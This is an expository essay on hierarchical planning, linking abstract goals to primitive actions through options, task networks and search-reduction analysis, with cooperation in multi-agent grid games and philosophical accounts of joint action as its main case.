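# Connecting High-Level Goals to Low-Level Actions in Hierarchical Planning, with Cooperation as the Main Case

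## Planning at two levels

In hierarchical planning, a program first chooses a few large steps, such as getting to the station and taking the train, and then works out the detail of each step, down to movements it can carry out directly. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied such planners since the early 1970s, at first for robots that pushed boxes between rooms.

People leave out detail in much the same way. *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory essay in The Gradient, uses the example of a beef recipe that says "cut 4 carrots into slices". A cook doesn't need to be told which hand holds the knife or which muscle to contract, but a machine needs something to fill in those details. The abstraction gap is the distance between a large step and the movements that should carry it out.

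Cooperation is a clear example of the gap between high-level goals and low-level actions. A designer can make "cooperate with your partner" the top-level goal of a plan, but no single movement always counts as cooperating, because that depends on what the partner wants. Stepping aside in a corridor, for instance, helps a colleague who wants to pass but hinders one who wants to hand over a parcel.

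### A floor with four rooms

A small grid from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The grid has four rooms divided into cells. A single hallway cell joins each pair of neighbouring rooms, so every room has two exits. An agent must get from one cell to another.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, which here is the agent's cell. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. These are its *primitive actions*, meaning moves it can execute directly. Each action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays where it is.

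A *reward* is a number that the environment returns after each action. Here the reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The *discount factor*, 0.9 in this example, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so the agent does better by reaching the goal sooner. If moves never slipped, a cell 4 steps from the goal would be worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and a cell 12 steps away would be worth about 0.28.

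A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value in a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, if the agent starts there and follows the policy, where γ is the discount factor. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

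So far there is only one level. A second level can record only which room the agent is in, not where in the room it stands. Each description at this level is an *abstract state*, which covers many cells. Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, produces such states by dropping terms from the problem description. An *abstract action*, such as "go to the east hallway", stands for many possible sequences of moves. Reinforcement learning usually represents it as an *option*, which is a policy with rules for where it may start and when it stops. Eppe, Gumbsch and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical principles of embodied reinforcement learning*, draw the distinction between these two kinds of abstraction from cognitive psychology. Either kind can be used without the other. For example, Sutton and colleagues' hallway options group many moves into one action but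 leave the grid as detailed as before.

An *abstract plan* for an agent in the upper-left room might be to reach the east hallway, then the south hallway, then the goal cell. Each hallway is a *subgoal*, an intermediate state that the high level sets for the low level to reach. *Refinement* replaces each step of the plan with more detailed ones, down to primitive actions. A fixed list of actions such as "right, right, down" can fail here because moves slip, so the low level needs a policy that gives an action for whichever cell the agent lands in.

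Sutton and colleagues used this floor to show how the second level speeds up planning. Their planner started with a value of zero in every cell except the goal, then swept over the grid repeatedly, updating each cell from the values of the cells that one action could lead to. With the four moves, accurate values spread outward by one cell per sweep, and most cells were still at zero after two sweeps. With hallway options in place of the moves, and a hallway as the goal, the first sweep gave accurate values throughout the two adjoining rooms, and the second gave them for the whole floor. However, this comparison leaves out the work of producing the options and the accurate predictions of where each would end and how long it would take, because the experimenters gave the planner both.

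### Why anyone plans in levels

The usual argument for levels is that a planner would otherwise have too many sequences of moves to search. Ignoring slips, if the goal is 12 steps away and each step offers 4 possible moves, there are 4¹², or 16,777,216, sequences of that length. A planner that tries them blindly may have to go through them all.

Now suppose an abstract plan splits the route at two hallways, leaving three gaps of 4 steps each. Each gap has 4⁴ = 256 candidate sequences. The planner can fill the gaps one at a time, so the numbers of candidates add instead of multiplying, and the total is 3 × 256 = 768. The planner also has to find the abstract plan, but with two exits to a room there are only 4 ways to pick two hallways in a row. The whole search is about twenty thousand times smaller than a search over all 12 steps at once.

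The figure of 16.8 million sequences overstates the work ordinary planning requires on a grid this small. Many of those sequences pass through the same cells, and a planner that keeps a record of the cells it has visited never has to examine more cells than the grid contains. The comparison becomes realistic when there are too many states to list, as when a robot must track dozens of boxes and doors and what its partners are doing.

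Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, put the calculation in general form. Let b be the number of actions available at each step, k the length of a gap and ℓ the length of the finished plan. Direct search costs on the order of bˡ, with ℓ in the exponent. Each gap costs about bᵏ. If there are n levels, and each refinement makes the plan k times longer, then ℓ = kⁿ and the total work is

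bᵏ × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹),

which, for a fixed k, grows roughly in proportion to ℓ. With b and k both equal to 4 and three levels, a 64-step plan costs 256 × 21 = 5,376. The direct search would cost 4⁶⁴, a number with 39 digits.

Knoblock (1991) derived this well-known reduction from exponential to linear search, along with a set of assumptions sufficient for it, in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*. The number of levels has to grow with the problem. With only two levels and gaps that stay at 4 steps, a longer task means a longer abstract plan, and searching for that plan soon takes most of the computation.

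The saving depends on three assumptions about the gaps:

- They are short. A gap that needs about ℓ steps of its own costs as much as the original problem, and the abstract plan has achieved nothing.
- They are independent, so that filling one never spoils another. Suppose the agent must pick up a key on the first stretch to open a door on the second. The planner then has to search both stretches together, at a cost of 4⁸ = 65,536. If all three stretches interact, the cost is back at 16.8 million.
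- They always have a solution. Otherwise the planner must discard the abstract plan and find another, and it can end up doing more work than a planner without levels.

Several agents can also fill independent gaps in an abstract plan at the same time. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, calculated that this can cut the search further, from linear to logarithmic. The assumption of independence must then hold between agents too, and it often will not when they share a corridor.

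Adding levels saves effort but does not improve the best achievable plan. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, their overview of the field, that primitive actions alone can always express an optimal policy. A fixed set of abstract actions may exclude that policy, and a hierarchy poorly matched to the problem can even slow learning. Someone with one task and unlimited computing time would do best without any hierarchy. Levels are useful when a problem is too large to solve directly, or when the builder can spread the work of making abstract actions across a family of related problems.

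### Two traditions

Symbolic planning came first. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The solver models the world as a set of logical statements, such as "box B is at place a". Each action is described by an *operator*, which has preconditions that must hold before the solver can apply it, and effects that list the statements to add and delete. All other statements stay the same. The solver searches for a sequence of operators that turns the initial model into one where the goal is true.

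Nilsson and Fikes distinguished an operator, which the planner applies to a description of the world, from the routine that moves the robot. If the operator for pushing a box lists "the box is at b" among its effects, the planner will assume the box ends up there, whether or not it snags on the carpet. In this sense, the abstraction gap already existed in a planner with only one level of operators.

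Sacerdoti (1974), in *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces*, extended STRIPS into ABSTRIPS, which grades preconditions by how critical they are, plans with only the critical ones, and then adds the others level by level. In Sacerdoti's examples, it solved problems with much less effort. But according to *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*, the grading assumes that details do not interfere with one another, and it can slow the planner when they do.

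What counts as a detail depends on the problem. A robot that only has to carry boxes between rooms can open doors as it comes to them, so its abstract plan can ignore doors. But if the task is to leave a particular door shut, the abstract plan should include that door. Knoblock's program ALPINE therefore builds a separate hierarchy for each problem, which took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds of computing time in the domains he tried.

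Hierarchical task networks start instead from a list of tasks. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) defines a primitive task as one that corresponds to an action and a compound task as one that needs breaking down. A *method* pairs a compound task with a network of smaller tasks and constraints, such as the order in which they must happen. The planner keeps replacing compound tasks until only primitive ones remain. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains that a solution has to accomplish the tasks on the list, so reaching a suitable end state some other way does not count. The methods contain much of the knowledge about how to break large tasks into small ones, and in the classic systems a person wrote them.

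Researchers have recently begun using language models to guide the search in hierarchical planning. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) had nine models write heuristics for seven standard planning domains. A heuristic is a rule for guessing which branch of the search is most promising. A configuration fixed beforehand solved more problems than either of two established general-purpose heuristics in the same planner. The researchers matched the number of problems solved by PANDA, a leading hierarchical planner, only by combining the best results of all nine models after the fact.

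Hierarchical reinforcement learning developed separately, from the 1990s on. Its agents learn from rewards, and their designers need not specify what each action does. In feudal learning, an early design, a high-level module called a manager sets tasks for the modules below it and rewards them for completing those tasks, without tracking how they do so. In hierarchical abstract machines, the designer writes a partial program that fixes most of the behaviour, and the agent learns how to make the remaining choices. MAXQ, another method of the period, splits the value of a subtask into the reward collected during it and the reward that the larger task yields afterwards. It optimises each subtask separately, which, as The Gradient points out, can leave the overall behaviour far from optimal. Options, the most widely used formulation, also date from the 1990s.

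In much of the early work, people specified the hierarchy by hand. Klissarov and colleagues survey attempts to have agents discover it from their own experience, from recorded data or with the help of language models, and they consider it still unclear what makes a hierarchy good. The effects of a symbolic operator are written down explicitly, but the real robot's action may not have those effects. A learned skill has worked in practice, but only under its training conditions, and often nobody has written down what it guarantees.

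### Four ways the levels come apart

An agent that plans at two levels can fail in four ways, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

A high-level goal may have no definition in terms of actions. If a parent tells two children to play nicely, the family can know every move the children made and still disagree about whether they obeyed, because nobody said which sequences of moves count. A program can check whether an agent has achieved "reach the east hallway" because the goal names a cell on the grid. But "be considerate to the other agent" doesn't refer to anything on the grid, so a planner cannot begin to refine it until somebody supplies a test.

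Sometimes the goal is clear but the abstract plan has no refinement. Suppose a traveller books two flights with twenty minutes between them, but the walk between gates takes forty. The itinerary looks sensible, but no walking route gets the traveller to the second gate in time. The same thing happens on the four-room floor if builders brick up a hallway that still appears on the room-level map.

A plan can also fail when a good refinement exists and the agent carries it out, but the actions don't have the intended result. For example, a host hides a spare key and texts the guest where to find it, but the text never arrives. The host has completed every step, yet the guest still can't get in. On the grid, an agent heading for one hallway can slip into the other. Sutton and colleagues designed their hallway policies to keep that chance small, but could not remove it. If a planner checks only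 that the movements are finished, it will carry on from the wrong room after such a slip. The safeguard is to check the step's *postcondition*, which must be true afterward for the step to count as done.

Finally, a plan that worked may fail in a new *scenario*, a different combination of environment, partners and payoffs. A pedestrian from London who looks right before stepping off the kerb is in danger in Paris, where the nearest traffic comes from the left. Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot that has learned to open doors but encounters a stuck one that needs a push and a jiggle. In the four-rooms task, Sutton and colleagues moved the goal from a hallway to the middle of a room. The hallway options alone could no longer solve the task, because they all end at hallways. When the planner was given back its four primitive moves alongside the options, it had close to correct values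 across the whole floor by the fourth sweep.

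## Defining cooperation so that a planner can pursue it

No single movement always counts as cooperating, so a planner needs a definition of "cooperate" before it can refine that goal into moves.

In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016) defined an action as cooperative if it efficiently serves the utility of everyone involved, a definition that a program can calculate with. They built a planner on this definition and compared it with people playing the same games. Logicians and philosophers had long argued that acting together takes more than a good result for the group, and their arguments matter most to a designer when a partner quits halfway.

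### A game made only of movements

The setting is a *stochastic game*, which extends the Markov decision process to several agents. The next state depends on the combination of all the agents' actions, and each agent has its own utility function in place of a single reward.

In the grid games, two players each steer a coloured circle. On every turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move to a neighbouring square or stay put. A player loses 1 point for trying to move and nothing for staying. If both try to enter the same square, one of them gets it at random, but both lose the point. They cannot swap places or push each other aside. A player who reaches a goal square of their own colour earns 10 points, and the round ends immediately. Both can therefore earn the 10 points only by reaching their goals on the same turn, so a player who gets next to a goal early has to wait there if the partner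 is to score too.

Some of these grids are *coordination games*, in which the players have the same interests but must settle on the same plan. In one, the players succeed if both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. Others are *social dilemmas*, in which each player gains by competing, but all do better if all cooperate. For example, two players can each take a longer route to a goal at the side or race for a goal in the middle. If both race, they collide and only one scores.

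Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with a table that lists Blue's payoff first and Yellow's second. The group values in brackets are the unweighted averages of the two payoffs.

| | Yellow cooperates | Yellow competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue cooperates** | 7, 7 (group 7) | −1, 8 (group 3.5) |
| **Blue competes** | 8, −1 (group 3.5) | 4, 4 (group 4) |

Under the rules of the grid, a score of 7 means reaching a goal in three moves, 8 means reaching it in two, and −1 means wasting one move. Blue does better by competing whatever Yellow does, getting 8 instead of 7 if Yellow cooperates and 4 instead of −1 if Yellow competes. Yellow is in the same position. If both follow this reasoning, they get 4 each, when they could have had 7 each by cooperating.

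### Planning as if one agent moved both players

The cooperative mode of the planner starts from a group utility,

U_G = w U₁ + (1 − w) U₂,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much player 1 counts relative to player 2. At w = 0.5 the two count equally and the group values are those in the table, so the best outcome is for both to cooperate. Blue would still gain a point by competing. But the planner is looking for the best pair of actions, not for Blue's best reply to Yellow. Philosophers and economists call this kind of thinking *team reasoning*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, they developed it because standard game theory struggles to explain why cooperating in such games can be rational.

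Next, the planner imagines a single agent that controls both players. This turns the game into an ordinary Markov decision process, and the planner can solve it with the same kind of repeated sweeps as on the four-room floor. A state now records where both players are, and an action is a pair of moves (a₁, a₂). The value of a pair in state s is

Q_G(s, a₁, a₂) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) × [U_G + γ max Q_G(s′, a₁′, a₂′)],

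where the sum runs over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the pairs of moves available there. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The planner then converts values into a *joint policy*, which gives the actions of all agents together. It uses the softmax formula, which makes the probability of each pair of actions proportional to exp(β Q_G). The number β controls how strictly the policy favours the best pair. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set it to 4, so a pair worth one point more than another is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. Because the policy covers every state, it also specifies what the two agents should do after a failed attempt, such as a collision.

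Blue cannot control Yellow, however, so the planner derives a policy for Blue alone by adding up the joint probabilities over everything Yellow might do (marginalising). Suppose that at a narrow gap the joint policy assigns probability 0.90 to "Blue goes, Yellow waits", 0.05 to the reverse, 0.04 to both waiting and 0.01 to both going. Blue then goes with probability 0.90 + 0.01 = 0.91, and Yellow waits with probability 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.94. Each player does its part in the joint plan and expects the other to do the same. If two joint plans are equally good, the players may pick different ones, so they need a convention to break the tie.

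This closes part of the abstraction gap. A hallway option is a stored policy for one building, whereas "cooperate" is now a procedure that works out the moves for any grid with known rules and utilities. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, reports that people are similarly flexible. Strangers returned each other's cooperation even when the game changed after every interaction and they had to find new moves each time.

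The calculation takes more work as the group grows. Two players with five choices each have 25 pairs of actions to compare in every state, but five players have 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Collins (2026) lists the effort of long-term planning as an open problem for models of lasting collaboration.

The planner also needs to know what its partner wants. In these games, everyone can see which goal belongs to whom. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) drops the assumption that partners want the same things. Each agent has its own set of goals, some of which it can reach alone and some of which take two or more agents. An agent should consider only those of its goals that need no help or that a teammate shares. If moving a table takes two agents and nobody else wants it moved, the agent should pursue a goal it can reach alone. A group-utility planner given the wrong utilities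 for its partner would instead make a plan that depends on help the partner won't give.

### Competing, and choosing a mode

Competing, like cooperating, doesn't correspond to any particular movement. In the competitive mode, each player maximises its own utility, assuming the other does the same. This would lead to an endless regress, since Blue's best move depends on Yellow's, which depends on Blue's. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the regress with *level-K* planning, borrowed from behavioural game theory. A level-0 player heads for its goal as if nobody else were on the grid. A level-1 player predicts the moves of a level-0 opponent, treats them as part of the environment and plans the best response. A level-2 player does the same against a level-1 opponent, and so on. The experiments used level 1, and higher levels gave similar results.

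Competing in this sense does not mean wanting to harm the other player. In a coordination game, a self-interested player may let the other through because a collision would be bad for both of them.

A high-level planner chooses between the two modes. After each round, it estimates which mode the partner was using by comparing how likely the partner's moves would be under each. It then applies a simple rule such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates if the partner cooperated last time and competes otherwise. Tit-for-tat usually copies actions, which works only in games whose actions have fixed labels, but a planner that copies modes can also use it in games without them.

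The high-level choice also protects the agent, because an agent that always plans for the group keeps taking the long route while its partner races to the middle, and scores −1 each time. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested a strategy that infers its partners' preferences and strategies before deciding how to treat them. In simulated evolution, it outcompeted existing fixed strategies and sustained cooperation across a wider range of environments.

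### Comparing the planner with people

To test the two-mode planner, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues paired people online and had each pair play 30 rounds of one game. About 50 pairs played each of four games, two coordination games and two social dilemmas. Players earned bonuses in proportion to their points. They did not know the number of rounds, because a player who knows which round is last has a reason to compete in it, and then in the round before it.

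The researchers counted a round as cooperative if both players reached a goal. For each pair, they compared the actual share of cooperative rounds with the share the model predicted. They did the same with two reduced versions of the model, each with only one mode. In the table below, a correlation of 1 means the predicted and actual shares rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

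| Game | Both modes | Competitive mode only | Cooperative mode only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game A | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Coordination game B | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Social dilemma C | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Social dilemma D | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

The correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 don't measure how well the model could predict the play of a pair it had no data on. For each prediction, the model was given all of that pair's earlier rounds, so by round 20 it had 19 rounds of evidence. Many pairs settle into a habit, so a rule that predicts a repeat of the last round might also do well, but the published comparison doesn't include such a rule.

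In the social dilemmas, neither mode alone comes close to predicting what pairs do, and in game D both are useless. People there seem to be choosing whether to cooperate, so a planner needs to model that choice to predict what they do. In coordination game B, the cooperative mode alone reaches 0.91, so modeling the choice adds little to the prediction. The experiment tested how well the planner describes people, but not whether people would do well with it as a partner.

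### Benefit by accident

Group utility seems too broad a test of cooperation if it is applied to behaviour without regard to the planning procedure, because any pair of actions that serves both parties well would pass. *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia, 2022) describes a case of this kind. Hunters from two villages on opposite sides of a mountain set out after the same bear, each unaware of the other. They shoot at the same moment, and the two shots together kill the bear, though neither would have done so alone. Both hunters get what they wanted, and each needed the other's shot, yet most people would hesitate to say that they cooperated.

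The planning model gives a better answer if we define cooperation as the procedure that produced the actions. Neither villager planned for a group, because each acted as a level-0 player, as though no one else were on the mountain. But the experiment's measure has the same weakness as the behavioural test. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that two players in a coordination game can reach their goals together by luck.

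The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, so you can't tell from the movements alone whether people are acting jointly. For Searle, each dancer has an intention of the form "we are running to the shelter", which is a different kind of attitude from an ordinary intention.

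Butterfill and Sinigaglia require much less. Their test is whether the actions have a *collective goal*, which means that something coordinates all of them in a way that would normally bring the outcome about. An intention can do this, but so can a habit or a scent trail, so ants farming fungus can qualify. Two friends who hide in the same tree and shoot the bear together pass the test, as would two players following the same joint policy. The villagers fail because nothing coordinates their shots. Since the test doesn't depend on human-like intentions, it suits machines and other animals. *Cooperation, cognition, and the elusive role of joint agency* (2025) draws on group hunting by wolves and dolphins to challenge the claim that only humans can act jointly.

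Critics object that such a lean account leaves out something essential, such as cooperation in Searle's sense or commitment to one another. Butterfill and Sinigaglia reply that this is partly an empirical matter. If the processes that coordinate people's actions also produce commitment, the account needs revising, but if the processes are separate, the critics need some other reason to call commitment essential. Until this is known, Butterfill and Sinigaglia accept neither the objection nor their own account. They also report that some of their audiences think the villagers *do* act jointly, which suggests that collecting intuitions may not settle the definition.

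The more demanding accounts easily exclude the villagers, since all of them require the partners to know about each other in some way. The best known is Michael Bratman's. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, takes the example of two people travelling to Boston and lists five conditions:

- Each intends that the two of them travel together.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the boot of a car.
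- Each intends that their *subplans*, the detailed plans by which they carry out the trip, fit together, and that they respond to each other along the way.
- Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does.
- All this is out in the open between them.

Bratman presents these conditions as sufficient but not necessary for acting together. The villagers meet none of them, but that alone doesn't prove they acted separately.

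The group-utility planner differs from Bratman's account on his third condition. If two people intend to paint a house, one all green and the other all purple, their subplans clash, and Bratman requires each to be disposed to resolve the clash. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that the policies in their model also mesh, since each player's policy includes expectations about what the other will do. But the players compute the group plan separately. If Blue and Yellow each assume a w that favours themselves, each will expect the other to go around, and their plans will clash. To fix this, the model has both players infer w from past rounds until they agree. Their plans can therefore come to mesh over time, but neither player aims to make them mesh.

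### An unfair split

In social dilemma C, one player has to go around the other. The player who takes the detour gets 7 points and the one who waits gets 9. At w = 0.5, the group value is 8 whoever goes around, so the two plans tie. With w set to 0.6 in Blue's favour, the plan in which Blue waits has a group value of 8.2 and the other has 7.8, so Yellow takes the detour.

Repeated play can turn this into a custom. Under the model's learning rule, a player who took the costly route last time becomes more likely to take it again. This makes turn-taking less likely, although people who share a chore often take turns. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that more patient agents, who hold out for the advantage, will gain the larger share.

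If the group value weights one player's payoff too heavily, a planner that maximizes it can exploit the other player. In the payoff table, when Blue competes and Yellow cooperates, the group value is 8w − (1 − w) = 9w − 1. This exceeds the 7 for mutual cooperation once w is above 8/9. With w = 0.9, a planner in cooperative mode would therefore rate it best for the group that Blue race for the middle while Yellow loses a point.

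The richer accounts do little to prevent this. Bratman's travellers can have different reasons for going, and his conditions don't require them to carry equal amounts of luggage. Bratman (2008) even finds it plausible that people can share an activity when one has coerced the other into it. A collective goal requires coordination, but one party can do most of the work in a well-coordinated team. The accounts of joint commitment and shared plans, described below, lead partners to help each other succeed, but partners can do this even when the bargain is bad for one of them.

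A designer who cares about fairness therefore has to specify it separately. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that the group utility can include a penalty for inequality or a reward for merit. If the planner subtracted half the difference between the two players' scores from their average, the 9–7 split would be worth 8 − 1 = 7. The planner would then prefer an equal split of 7.5 each, even though the total is one point lower. How large the penalty should be is a judgement about what the partners owe each other, which the planner cannot derive from the rules of the game.

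### A partner who drops out

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) examines what keeps a two-car convoy together. Driver A is leading driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. Then A realises that he doesn't know where B lives. His goal is impossible, so he gives it up and speeds away, leaving B puzzled. Good will doesn't solve the problem, because if B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to pull over at all.

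Treating the pair as one agent that keeps its goal until both believe it achieved or impossible does not solve the problem, because the two can learn different things. If A privately discovers that the goal is impossible, A drops it, and the pair no longer has it even though B knows nothing of the discovery. Ending the commitment whenever the drivers stop being sure of each other would be worse, since any moment of doubt would end the convoy.

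Levesque and colleagues solve this with a *weak goal*. An agent has a weak goal to bring about p in any one of three situations:

- It doesn't yet believe that p is true, and it wants p to come about.
- It believes that p is true, and it wants both partners to know this.
- It believes that p can never be true, and it wants both partners to know this.

Two agents have a *joint persistent goal* to achieve p when they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that they both want it. They must also keep mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal, until they agree that p has been achieved, that it is impossible, or that their reason for pursuing it no longer holds. Agents mutually believe something when each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on.

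A partner who privately concludes that the goal has been achieved or is impossible is therefore not free to leave, but becomes committed to telling the other. The proof assumes that telling the other is always possible, but a driver in a tunnel may be unable to. Levesque and colleagues also explain why it is rational for an agent to keep working when its partner might already have given up. The agent may waste some effort, but it can rely on its partner to tell it. If both quit at the first suspicion, the project fails.

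Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, think this demands too much. Their account, *SharedPlans*, is the closest to hierarchical planning. For example, Kate and Dan agree to cook dinner. Kate will make the appetiser, Dan will make the lasagne, and they will make the dessert together. They need a mutually believed *recipe*, a set of smaller actions that make up the large one. Each must intend that the dinner gets made and that the other succeeds in their part. Each smaller action needs its own plan, made by one or both of them, that goes down to actions someone can do directly. Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagne, but she should tell him if they will need the same pan at the same time. The plan can be incomplete at any level while they are working on it.

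If Dan burns the lasagne but still intends that dinner happen, he will tell Kate when he thinks telling her would help. If he has lost interest in the dinner, SharedPlans doesn't require him to tell her, and he will do so only if some other intention gives him a reason, such as wanting to cook with her again. Grosz and Kraus note that some people explain themselves and others don't, and that "we can design computer agents to exhibit either behavior."

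Levesque and colleagues do let partners quit under conditions agreed in advance, such as an expiry date, but both partners must know that the condition has been met. The two accounts differ on whether an agent that no longer cares about the goal must still tell its partner.

Philosophers disagree on a similar question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Gilbert observes that if two people are walking together and one strides ahead, the other is entitled to complain. She concludes that the walkers have obligations to each other and that neither can withdraw without the other's agreement. Many find that too strong. Bratman answers that a string quartet can play superbly because its members' plans interlock, even if all of them have declared that they owe each other nothing. He thinks partners usually keep going because each one's intention depends on the other's,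 for example when a trip would be no fun alone. That explains why they continue, but it doesn't ensure that a partner who stops will tell the other. Butterfill and Sinigaglia's account doesn't ensure this either, since the collective goal ends when the coordination does.

The planner of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues responds to a deserter by switching to the competitive mode in the next round. It has no action for giving notice, and little need of one in a game where both players see the whole grid. A designer could add a message to the list of primitive actions and let the planner keep track of what its partner doesn't know. Suppose that the sender loses 1 point by sending a message, and the partner avoids 6 wasted moves worth 1 point each. At w = 0.5 the message raises the group utility by 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so an agent in cooperative mode would send it without a special rule. But an agent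 that has switched to competing no longer counts its partner's losses, so it would only see a loss of 1 point. If a quitting agent must warn its partner, the designer has to make the warning a requirement that still applies after the agent changes mode.

*Exploring an Imagined "We" in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a shared reward is enough to keep a team cooperating. Three people, unable to talk, hunted computer-controlled stags and shared the reward for every catch. The stags ran faster than they did, so they could succeed only by chasing the same one. The groups kept hunting well when the number of stags rose from one to two and then four. Simulated hunters that only shared the reward did well with one stag, but their teamwork broke down as more were added. Other simulated hunters each imagined the team as a single agent, inferred from everyone's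 movements which stag that agent was after, and then played their part in catching it. Extra stags distracted these hunters much less, and they behaved more like the people.

This result is evidence against relying on a common reward alone. It does not directly test the group-utility planner, which models the team as a single agent in addition to using a common reward. But that planner treats equally good targets as interchangeable, so its builder still has to add something to keep the team chasing the stag it started with.

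## Choosing the abstract actions

The group-utility planner compares every pair of primitive actions in every state, which is practical on a small grid but not in a workshop. If a wheeled robot with an arm has to hand a metal part to a colleague across the room, searching over its motor commands would take far too long. Its designer therefore needs abstract actions such as "go to the bench" and "hand over the part". The designer can build these in several ways, which differ in what the high level can assume about an action before the low level carries it out.

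### Options

In the definition of Sutton and colleagues, an option has three parts:

- a starting set I, which lists the states where the agent may begin the option
- a policy π, which chooses the primitive actions while the option runs
- a stopping condition β, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches.

For "open the door", the starting set contains the states where a door is present. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the stopping condition is that the door is open. A primitive action also counts as an option that always stops after a single step, so a planner can combine primitive actions with longer options.

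If β depends only on the current state, the option can't be set to stop after a fixed number of steps, such as 20. To allow this, the designer can let β depend on everything that has happened since the option began. Klissarov and colleagues mention that the option can instead stop with probability 1/20 at every step, which needs no memory and makes it last 20 steps on average.

To plan with an option, the high level needs a *model* of it, which predicts the reward collected on the way and the state where the option ends. For an option o that starts in state s and runs for k steps, the reward part is the expected value

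r(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ].

The other part gives a number for each state s′ where the option might end:

p(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ × P(o ends in s′ after k steps).

Because the discount factor γ is inside this sum, a late arrival counts for less than an early one. The value of a state, for an agent that chooses only among its options, then satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

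V(s) = maxₒ [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′)].

Planning with options uses the same equation as planning with primitive actions, but each update covers the whole run of an option. Because options take varying amounts of time, choosing among them forms a *semi-Markov decision process*, and planners can use the existing theory of such processes.

Suppose an option takes three steps, each with a reward of −1, and leads to a state worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted rewards add up to −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The final state contributes 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the option is worth 7.29 − 2.71 = 4.58.

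Suppose the option succeeds only 80% of the time, and that a failure takes the same three steps but ends in a state worth 0. The option is then worth 0.8 × 7.29 − 2.71 = 3.12. A high-level planner that ignores failure will still value it at 4.58 and choose it over a safe alternative worth 4, losing 0.88 on average each time. The option would have to succeed about 92% of the time to match the alternative.

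The success rate depends on the partner as well as the robot's skill. If the option is "put the part in the colleague's hand", a colleague who looks away half the time reduces its value to 0.5 × 7.29 − 2.71 = 0.94, though the robot's policy hasn't changed. The model therefore applies to the option in one environment, including the partner, and the designer has to estimate it again when the partner changes. The simplest way to estimate the model is to run the option many times from each state and average the results.

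Sutton and colleagues show that if the models are correct, a planner can achieve the values it computes for its options. They point out that this guarantee generally doesn't hold for planners that merge states. For example, if the high level records only that the robot is "in the workshop", it may assign the same value to positions where the handover is easy and positions where it is impossible.

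### Finishing an option or switching

So far the agent has run each option to its end, but it can also switch early. At each step, it can compare the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switch if choosing again is better. Sutton and colleagues proved that this never lowers the expected return. In their example, an agent crosses an open area using seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. If the agent switches early, it cuts the corners and takes 474 steps, close to the 425 of the best route in primitive actions.

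Switching early recovers only part of the loss if the high level learned its choices on the assumption that every option would run to its end. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects on a grid where each step costs 1. They compute the expected return for two high-level policies, each under both ways of running subtasks:

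| High-level policy optimised for | Agent finishes each subtask | Agent reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| finishing each subtask | −12 | −11 |
| reconsidering at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the agent reconsider a subtask before finishing it saves one step with the old policy, and optimising the policy for reconsideration saves three more. But the new policy does worse than the old one if the agent has to finish every subtask. A designer should therefore decide how the agent will run its subtasks before choosing the high-level policy.

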